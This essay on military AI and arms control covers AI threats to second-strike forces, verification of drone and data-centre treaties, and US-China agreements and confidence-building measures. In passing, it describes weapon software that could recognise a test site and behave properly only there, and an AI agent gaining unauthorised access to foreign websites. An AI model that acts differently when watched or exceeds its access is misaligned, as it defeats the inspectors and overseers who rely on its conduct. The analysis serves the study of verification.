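Secrecy can also reduce the number of weapons. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström argued this in their 2008 article "Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation". They consider a small country that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and refuses inspections. A larger country that might attack it has to allow for the possibility that the weapons exist. If that doubt is enough to deter an attack, the small country has less reason to build them.

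Suppose the larger country would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed opponent and lose 40 by attacking an armed one. It will hold back if it thinks the chance that the weapons exist is above 20 percent (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40). A small country that keeps this suspicion at 30 percent is as safe as one with a real arsenal, and it doesn't have to pay to build one.

The same reasoning could apply to a country that hints at having autonomous drones, but it assumes the larger country is cautious. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that Iraq no longer had. A government that fears the weapons a rival will have next year more than the ones the rival has now may also see uncertainty as a reason to attack soon.

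Ambiguity also affects third countries. It can spare the small country an arms build-up but lead a neighbour to start one to match weapons that may not exist.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

Uncertainty would do the most harm if it made a nuclear-armed state doubt its second-strike capability. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) describes five ways to protect this capability: building too many weapons for an enemy to destroy at once, hiding them, keeping them moving, putting them in hardened silos, or loosening the conditions for launching them.

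AI threatens hiding and movement in particular. Software could search satellite images for the lorries that carry mobile missiles, and estimate where each will go next. It could also combine faint signals from many underwater sensors to find a submarine that no single sensor would detect.

Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and any one of them could retaliate. If its rival has a 50 percent chance of finding each submarine, and the chances are independent, at least one will escape 94 percent of the time. If the chance of finding each rises to 90 percent, that figure falls to 34 percent.

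The submarines' owner does not know which of these is closer to the truth. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival's software finds only a tenth of submarines, and a 20 percent chance that it finds nine-tenths. The owner would then estimate the chance of losing all four in a surprise attack at about 13 percent. A government that believes this figure will want to reduce the risk, even though the software may be useless.

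A country that fears a surprise attack could build more submarines, but that takes many years. It would be quicker to adopt launch on warning for its land-based missiles. This makes the country less vulnerable to a surprise attack but more vulnerable to a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983. Its rival may notice the change and decide to prepare to strike even earlier. Ellison and colleagues call the resulting pressure "use-them-or-lose-them".

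Opacity makes this worse because other states can watch a rival spend years building submarine-hunting ships, but they cannot see it retrain its tracking software. The rival still needs enough sensors in the right places, though, and some of those are easier to spot.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. Iran, for example, reportedly kept many of its mobile launchers through weeks of AI-assisted American and Israeli strikes. A country attacking nuclear missiles would need to destroy nearly all of them within minutes, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy its cities. The Iranian case is weaker evidence about submarines, because finding one in the ocean is a different problem from finding a lorry.

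The attacker is uncertain too. Its software may have worked well in exercises, but the attacker cannot test it against the other side's whole force without starting a war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is sceptical of the "hype" about military AI and strategic stability. Her example is an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike.

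But doubts that restrain an attacker may not reassure the defender, whose leaders cannot see how unsure the rival is. When they decide whether to trust their submarines, they have to consider what the rival might be able to do. According to *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain when they have more confidence in their second-strike forces. If so, the danger is greatest for countries with small arsenals or few submarines, such as Pakistan and North Korea, and smaller for the United States and Russia.

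Complete secrecy may be less dangerous than partial secrecy. In the 1960s, Soviet leaders did not know how well the United States could track their submarines. They were more vulnerable than they thought, but because they did not know this, they were calmer and had no reason to put their other missiles on higher alert. Governments announce their military AI programmes and keep only the performance secret, so a rival knows enough to worry but cannot judge whether the worry is justified.

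More openness would help if the tracking software were poor and its owner could prove it, but proof that it was good would alarm the other side even more. Zatsepina considers several ways AI could stabilise deterrence, such as by detecting threats more reliably, but thinks they depend on transparent algorithms and mutual trust, which rival governments seldom have. Her article is conceptual and does not measure how leaders behave.

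### Evidence from war games and surveys

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on an attempt to measure this effect through a series of simulated crises between nuclear powers in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers ran the games as a randomised experiment, varying what players knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its national security institutions. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

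This is evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI will quickly push experienced officials to escalate. The evidence is fairly weak, because a game cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, and small experiments can easily miss a moderate effect. The games also tested only decisions during a crisis, so they could not show whether the same officials would spend more on weapons, or change the alert status of nuclear forces, over several years of worrying about a rival.

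Americans seem more willing to support AI weapons if another country is developing them. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons while 48 percent opposed it. If another country were developing them, 53 percent would support American development and 32 percent would oppose it, according to Gallup.

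The 14-point rise in support fits the logic of an arms race, but in the second question Gallup told people that the rival had a programme. It did not ask what the United States should do if nobody could tell whether the rival had one. Gallup also appears to have asked the same people both questions instead of randomly assigning each person one, so some may have changed their answers because the second question suggested a reason to.

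A 2019 survey experiment shows that framing can affect public support for military AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how researchers showed Americans different messages about AI competition with China. Most of the messages had little effect on people's preferences, but one produced a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment tested the effect of arguments, not of intelligence about Chinese weapons, and public opinion only indirectly influences what defence ministries build.

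## Why is military AI hard to bring under arms control?

Two rivals that build drones out of fear of each other could agree to stop, but each would want proof that the other had stopped. *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on monitoring AI by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes how a dispute over proof helped prevent a Cold War ban on all nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing the ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven.

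Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Inspections could also be used for spying. The two sides disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### Proof of compliance can help an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that inspections can expose cheating but can also endanger the country being inspected. Inspections have to make a country's weapons visible enough to show compliance, "but not so much as to threaten its security", a phrase from their article quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligent AI. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Failed arms control is usually explained by governments' fear of cheating, but because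 of this trade-off, more inspectors alone would not solve the problem.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that to prove it keeps a banned weapon off its military bases, a country has to tell its rival where the bases are. In a war, the rival could use that list to choose targets. No inspection procedure can remove this risk, because the information that proves compliance also helps the rival attack.

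A state that admits inspectors also risks exposing things they did not come to check. An inspector who comes to look at a battleship also sees the rest of the naval base, and may even leave with dust on their shoes that is useful for intelligence. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and both sides quietly accepted it.

In a hypothetical example, a treaty limits missile launchers, and one government needs 12 inspections a year to be confident of catching serious cheating. Its rival will accept no more than eight, because it believes inspectors would learn enough about its bases from a ninth to plan an attack, so no number satisfies both. If the first government needed only five, any number from five to eight would satisfy both.

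Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the superpower rivalry of the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That share is large, but it comes from only three contexts, and a government that simply wants more weapons can always use fear of spying as a pretext.

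### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so inspectors need more information to detect cheating.

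Integration is how widely a country uses the technology in its armed forces and its economy. Long-range rockets have only two main uses, strategic strikes (nuclear or otherwise) and space launches. Ships have many uses, so an inspector in a shipyard would also learn about vessels that the treaty does not cover.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both variables and used case studies to examine how each variable affected arms control.

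| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range ballistic missiles | Close inspection reveals too much, but states need less of it: aircraft, naval vessels |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | States need close inspection but can usually accept it: nuclear technology | Inspectors need to see a lot and would learn too much: drones, cyber weapons, space technology |

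Drones and cyber weapons fall into a category that researchers call the "dead zone". They found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons and gave up. One difficulty is that even a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

*The Manhattan Trap* applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that arms control for AI "in general" is unlikely to succeed. Military AI looks very hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how developers make it, how forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert a civilian version. A trained model is a computer file. Engineers can use the same chips and methods to train it to find missile launchers or delivery vans,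 and then install it in a drone that looks like any other. Retraining a model that finds vans to find launchers might take only days.

AI is also deeply integrated with other military systems, so an inspector who traced the Maven Smart System's recommendations to their origins would learn about many other military data sources.

However, a treaty would not have to cover AI in general. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, favours guardrails on the most destabilising uses rather than limits on development. A ban on software that can order a nuclear launch would hardly affect the civilian economy. It would still be difficult to verify, because a country would lose more by showing a rival its nuclear command software than by showing almost anything else. The integration variable does not fully capture this difficulty, since the software has few uses.

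Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to control in their data, yet New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up are key obstacles, according to a 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Vaynman and Volpe's ratings also involve judgement. They draw both the ratings and the explanations for failed negotiations from the same case studies, so a researcher who knows that negotiations failed may be more likely to rate a technology as indistinguishable.

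### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better sensors could replace some of the inspectors, but they solve only part of the problem, as Vaynman's 2021 article explains. Satellites help because they can photograph a rival's bases without permission. They do this whether or not there is a treaty, so a government that uses the pictures to check compliance learns nothing it could not have learned anyway. This kind of monitoring suits missile silos but not targeting software.

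Equipment that works inside the rival's territory is harder to accept. The two sides would have to limit what it collects, for example by building a camera with a low fixed resolution. Researchers who study nuclear warheads have worked on "information barriers", which remove sensitive design details before an inspector sees the result. They have also studied zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. The inspected country still has to believe that the equipment does only what the treaty allows. To prove this, the inspecting country might have to reveal how its sensors work.

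AI would be a powerful monitoring tool, so a government might not want a rival to use it. Daley points out that even brief compliance reports from a data centre could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. Software could combine these with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The inspected country also has to consider what better software might later find in the data it hands over today.

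In the example of the missile launchers, suppose AI lets the inspectors reach the same confidence with six visits instead of 12. The rival would tolerate eight, so an agreement looks possible. But if the software also reveals twice as much about the bases on each visit, the rival will tolerate only four, and there is still no agreement.

Cheaters can use new technology to hide violations, so more inspections are needed. Vaynman's conclusion is mixed, "with considerable pessimism". Her framework predicts the direction of these effects but not their size, so it cannot show in advance whether AI monitoring would help a particular treaty.

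### A treaty on human approval

These problems would affect, for example, a treaty that allowed armed drones to fire only after a person had approved the target. An inspector from a rival country would have to check whether the drones complied.

| The inspector asks for | What it could show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The control code | The firing command waits for an operator's approval | How the drone navigates, uses its radio link and responds to jamming |
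| The model's weights | The drone attacks the vehicle that the operator approved, not a similar one nearby | Which decoys and camouflage fool it, and perhaps where the training pictures came from |
| Logs from real missions | Operators approved past strikes, and how long they took | Locations, tactics, the pace of operations and past mistakes |
| A live test | The drone holds its fire when nobody approves or the link fails | How it behaves under jamming, and in which conditions it fails |

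The control code matters most to an inspector, because the instruction to wait for approval is probably a few lines of ordinary software and not part of the AI model. But reading only those lines isn't enough, because another part of the program might generate the approval signal by itself. The inspector needs to see everything that can trigger the weapon.

An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and neither can its owner. The inspector would instead have to run the model on a large number of pictures, which is also how an enemy would look for its weaknesses. The owner could edit the logs unless secure hardware prevented it. In a live test, the software could identify the test site from its coordinates and behave properly only there.

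Even with full access to a targeting system, an inspector could not be sure that human approval of its targets involved careful review. An operator might approve 50 targets with one click, or spend 20 seconds on each, as Israeli officers reportedly did with many of the names from Lavender. The code would be the same if the operator studied every target carefully.

Days after an inspector approves a set of drones, their owner could send them an update that changes one setting from "wait for approval" to "fire if the link is lost". The drones would still look the same.

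The inspector could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and checking it again on a later visit. Random checks can work well against cheating already under way. If 50 of 1,000 drones carried the forbidden software, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. But the owner can comply with the treaty in peacetime and keep the update on a server until a war begins. Until then, even a check of all 1,000 drones would find nothing.

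Chips that run only approved software could block the update, but the rival would then have a veto over the software in the owner's weapons. An army that needs new protection against jamming every few weeks could not wait for its rival to approve each version, and it would worry that the chips contained a hidden way to disable the drones.

The treaty could still make cheating harder. Engineers would have to write and test the forbidden version in secret, and crews would have to train with it before commanders would trust it. Each additional person involved might reveal the violation, so whistleblowers could be more useful than inspectors for this treaty.

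### Why states wait

Governments seldom try to agree on limits before their armies come to depend on such weapons. Arms control mostly concerns technologies that at least one side already has. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper last revised in May 2026, attributes this to secrecy. A country that leads in a new technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Secrecy also makes it hard for governments to judge their relative progress, so the leader may believe its advantage will last and see little reason to limit it. By the time it learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is caught in a competition it cannot win.

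Canfil models this argument mathematically and supports it with case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems and data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. He concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to expect a short lead.

Another obstacle to agreement is that states want to stay flexible while they are beginning to adopt a technology. On this point, Perry World House cites "The Opacity Trap", Canfil's 2026 article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies.

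Expecting a short lead in AI may be necessary for a government to show restraint early, but the American experience suggests that it isn't enough. Robert Work expected the American lead to be short, and his answer was to keep innovating rather than to propose limits.

Delay makes arms control harder. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, argues that governments have a chance to cooperate on newer technologies because their diplomatic positions have not yet hardened. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

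Distrust gives states another reason to delay arms control. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, claims that China favours arms control for AI partly because it "intends to cheat" while the rule of law binds the United States and its allies. This is advocacy, and nobody can test how China would treat an agreement that does not exist. But if American officials believe the claim, they will insist on very intrusive inspections, which would worsen the trade-off between transparency and security.

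### What chips and data centres could prove

The largest AI models are much easier to detect than a drone's software, because companies train them in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. These chips need a lot of electricity and cooling and come from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors have something physical to find and count.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a monitoring system could use these features. The RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

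Companies and governments would first declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work really took place, that it followed the rules, that nobody used the same data centres for undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of this:

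- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on network cables could intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure things like power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage employees to report violations.
- Interviews with employees could reveal inconsistencies.
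- Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centres and false declarations.

If this worked, a country could prove that it had tested a large model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely, or that it had stopped developing one that failed. It would not have to hand over the model. Secure hardware could run the inspector's tests on the encrypted model and release little more than "pass" or "fail". This would provide much of the control over information that Vaynman considers necessary.

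Some of the technology for verifying compliance exists. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced chips with verification features, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, and that cheaters will probably be able to get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until there is substantial further research. Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies might have made. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

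A determined cheater will look for the weakest part of a verification system. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 40 percent of the time, the cheater will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection will be about 40 percent. Several layers of verification would raise that chance, provided that they did not all miss the same data centre for the same reason.

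Daley is more doubtful than Baker and colleagues that secure hardware could withstand a hostile state. He considers a treaty under which China and the United States would declare any AI training run above a certain size. To check the size of a run, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could then learn how quickly the other country can mobilise computing power and which of its facilities do national-security work.

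He expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty use this doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban faced a similar difficulty because a cheater might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could treat any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters could stress how hard evasion would be.

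Daley recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists test monitoring methods together before anyone negotiates a treaty. They would measure both what the methods detect and what secrets they leak. Scientists did something similar for nuclear testing, but it took two decades. AI monitoring has to be much quicker, including in how soon it detects each violation. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model, they cannot undo the copying.

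### Small models inside weapons

None of this would do much to verify compliance with the treaty on human approval for drones. Baker and colleagues list limits on specialised military models among the rules their system might check, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

Inspectors who monitor large training runs could still miss the training of small military models. Suppose a large run uses 4,000 chips for 90 days, or 360,000 chip-days of computing, while a model that recognises vehicles needs eight chips for five days, or 40 chip-days. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the large run, the missing 1 percent would still be enough to train 90 of the small models. A developer could also train them on a few computers in an ordinary office, which the monitoring system would not cover. Once trained, such a model can run on a small computer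 like the one Ukraine found in Russia's V2U drone.

Monitoring could reveal more about the large commercial models that armies have begun to use, but mostly about how companies make them. Inspectors might have confirmed how Anthropic trained Claude without learning that it ranked targets in Iran. To learn that, they would have needed to see officers' prompts and the model's outputs on a classified military network.

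Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and network devices might one day track even small uses of a large model, by keeping its weights encrypted except on approved chips. A government would have to accept monitored chips in its command posts, where the trade-off between transparency and security is probably most severe.

Any limit based on computing power will also become less effective over time. As chips get faster and training methods more efficient, a cheater needs less equipment every year. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation after training, which a limit on training would miss. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring cannot hold back a given capability forever, but they see it as a way to keep watch over the newest models while other countries prepare defences.

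### Slow armies and public standards

Perry World House acknowledges that the speed of AI development and the role of private companies make agreements harder, but thinks people often overstate both problems. Its paper introduces a project on AI and nuclear risk, so it mainly covers measures narrower than a general treaty on military AI.

Its answer to the problem of speed is that armies take a long time to absorb new technology, because they have to change their training, doctrine and routines before they gain much from it. An agreement reached now would therefore apply to capabilities that will take years to settle. Maven supports this point, since it took nine years to go from launch to a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon is trying to shorten such delays with its "30-day AI Model Parity" requirement, but getting a new model onto a network does not by itself change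 how officers work.

The argument that slow adoption gives negotiators time is weaker for systems already in use. An army may need years to introduce armed drones but only a weekend to update their software. Negotiators therefore have more time to agree on who must review a warning or authorise a strike than on what a particular version of the software is allowed to do.

Perry World House also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins. Companies and researchers have already published some of the standards and tests they use, and negotiators can refer to these more easily than to a classified programme. Two governments could agree, for example, that any model that helps interpret missile warnings must pass a published reliability test, without describing their own models to each other.

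A published test would not prove that the model in a command post was the one that had passed. The test might also predict performance in war poorly, because civilian tests are unlikely to include many jammed radars or camouflaged launchers. Governments that added such cases would have to decide how much to reveal about their own sensors.

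## What have governments agreed, and which confidence-building measures could work?

Governments have endorsed or voted for several statements on military AI since 2023. None provides for inspections, so states can support them without exposing secrets, and each state judges its own conduct.

The most detailed agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to review whether their AI systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train operators to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their service and make sure people can switch them off. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they do this, and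 each government decides what is appropriate. The February version included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, which the November version left out.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost the support of the largest military powers. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general "call to action" at The Hague in 2023. A similar number, this time without China, supported a somewhat more specific document in Seoul in 2024, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. These documents encourage states to share good practice but don't include any way to check what states do.

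The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. Russia argues that such talks belong in an existing Geneva forum on autonomous weapons, where decisions need consensus, so Russia can block them. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and invited governments to submit their views, but did not ask them for facts about weapons.

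A second resolution, in late 2025, called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. More than 100 states supported it, but dozens abstained. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

China prefers to work through the UN. Its joint statement with the Netherlands, a founder of the REAIM summits, supports a UN role and multilateral governance of military AI, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Like any large military power, China has less to lose from a slow UN process than from a small agreement that soon applies to its own forces.

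Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states turn promises of human control into practical steps by identifying which features of AI systems they find destabilising and starting with concrete goals they can reach soon.

### The agreements between Washington and Beijing

President Biden and President Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision and requires no disclosure or checks.

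President Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The American side proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report. Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

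The visit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

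The two official accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used only "AI". The wording could matter because most people use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and an official who reads it that way might not report a fault in ordinary targeting software.

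The announcement left out details that officials would need to operate the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

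Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This would be the broadest limit on military AI that the two countries have accepted, but it does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

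Taken literally, Bessent's sentence would cover every shot by an automatic missile-defence gun, which neither country is likely to have meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* takes it to cover "major" operations, and notes that neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

There is no clear public record of whether the exchange due in November took place or what it produced. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece from 24 November, still described it as planned for that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November, and counted the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round.

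Lonergan thinks it more useful to judge these agreements as confidence-building measures than as arms control. She argues that they are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. As a confidence-building measure, a communication channel could succeed without limiting any weapons if it stopped an accident from becoming a war.

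### What the Cold War measures required

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace the history of confidence-building measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they might fight a war, but neither wanted to start one through accident or misunderstanding. This gave them a reason to cooperate without trusting each other.

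The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed the risk that an American or Soviet officer would mistake harassment for an attack. The two countries' warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other. After talks that had begun in 1967, the two governments agreed to rules on dangerous manoeuvres, signals for warning other ships (including about nearby submarines), and regular meetings between the two navies to discuss incidents.

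Under the agreement, a captain could see for himself whether the other ship had come too close, and both navies could bring photographs and logs to the next meeting. Neither navy had to limit its number of ships or disclose what its radars could do. Deliberate confrontations still occurred. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

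The other precedent concerns military exercises, which can look like preparations for an invasion. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Invitations to foreign observers were voluntary. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise near Poland but left out the number of troops, and the other states had no right to send inspectors to count them.

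The Stockholm agreement of 1986 fixed some of these weaknesses. It lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice to 42 days. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in 1987.

These rules worked for things that outsiders could count. A large exercise involves trains, fuel and thousands of soldiers in the open, so a state that promised 10,000 troops and sent 40,000 would probably have been caught. But a test of new targeting software may involve only three engineers and a rack of computers. The Stockholm rules came a decade after Helsinki, when Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev had become much more open, so better relations may have been more a cause of the stricter rules than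 a result of the earlier ones.

Later examples had mixed results. India and China had signed several border agreements before their soldiers fought in the Himalayas in 2020. The agreements did not prevent the clashes, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths.

### The phone that nobody answers

The United States and China have had hotlines and military talks since the late 1990s, but these channels have often failed when relations were bad. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. In August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues to protest the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and the two governments did not agree to restore them until November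 2023.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying. Chinese officials refused their American counterparts' calls about it. The China specialist Carla Freeman, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to speak for themselves.

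Such a delay would be a serious problem for an AI channel, because experts cited in the same article warn that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's cyber operation was an attack. If Freeman is right that the delay comes from the people who have to authorise the answer, a new telephone line would not help much.

Routine contacts have gone better recently. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese and US navies met under their maritime safety agreement in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November, and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times is run by the Chinese state and has reason to stress cooperation, but the meeting dates and subjects are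 plausible and fairly specific.

These meetings show that the channels work when relations are good, but that is weak evidence that they would work in a crisis. The meetings may still help, because officers who have met twice a year are more likely to know whom to call and what a normal message looks like. The maritime talks resemble the Incidents at Sea meetings, where naval officers discussed the other side's past behaviour.

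### Comparing the proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the two governments. Sisson and Jiang belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. Horowitz and Scharre's older, broader list includes "rules of the road" for autonomous craft, which would work somewhat like the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

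A proposed confidence-building measure is more useful if it removes an uncertainty that could cause a crisis, reveals few secrets, and makes false statements easy to detect.

| Measure | Uncertainty it could reduce | Secret it puts at risk | Would a rival notice a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Whether an event was an accident or an attack | How the system failed, and how the other side detected it | Sometimes, if its own records contradict the caller |
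| Notice of tests and exercises | Whether a mass of drones is about to attack | Where and when to watch | Usually for flights, hardly ever for software tests |
| Shared testing standards | Whether the rival looks for dangerous faults | Sensors, and the conditions in which they fail | Rarely, without independent testers |
| Published review procedures | Who must approve a system, and on what grounds | Very little | Rarely, unless an insider or legislator speaks up |
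| Agreed definition of human control | What a promise of human control means | Which decisions machines already make | Rarely, because software and habits are hidden |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on NC3 | Whether a person chose to attack | Cyber methods, if a dispute requires evidence | It might detect the attack but not who or what began it |
| Rules of the road for autonomous craft | How a drone will behave near foreign forces | How the drone responds to signals | Usually, because crews on the spot can see |

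#### Incident hotlines

Governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but produce many more calls and expose more failures. Under Chan's, officials might not hear of a runaway agent until it had done damage.

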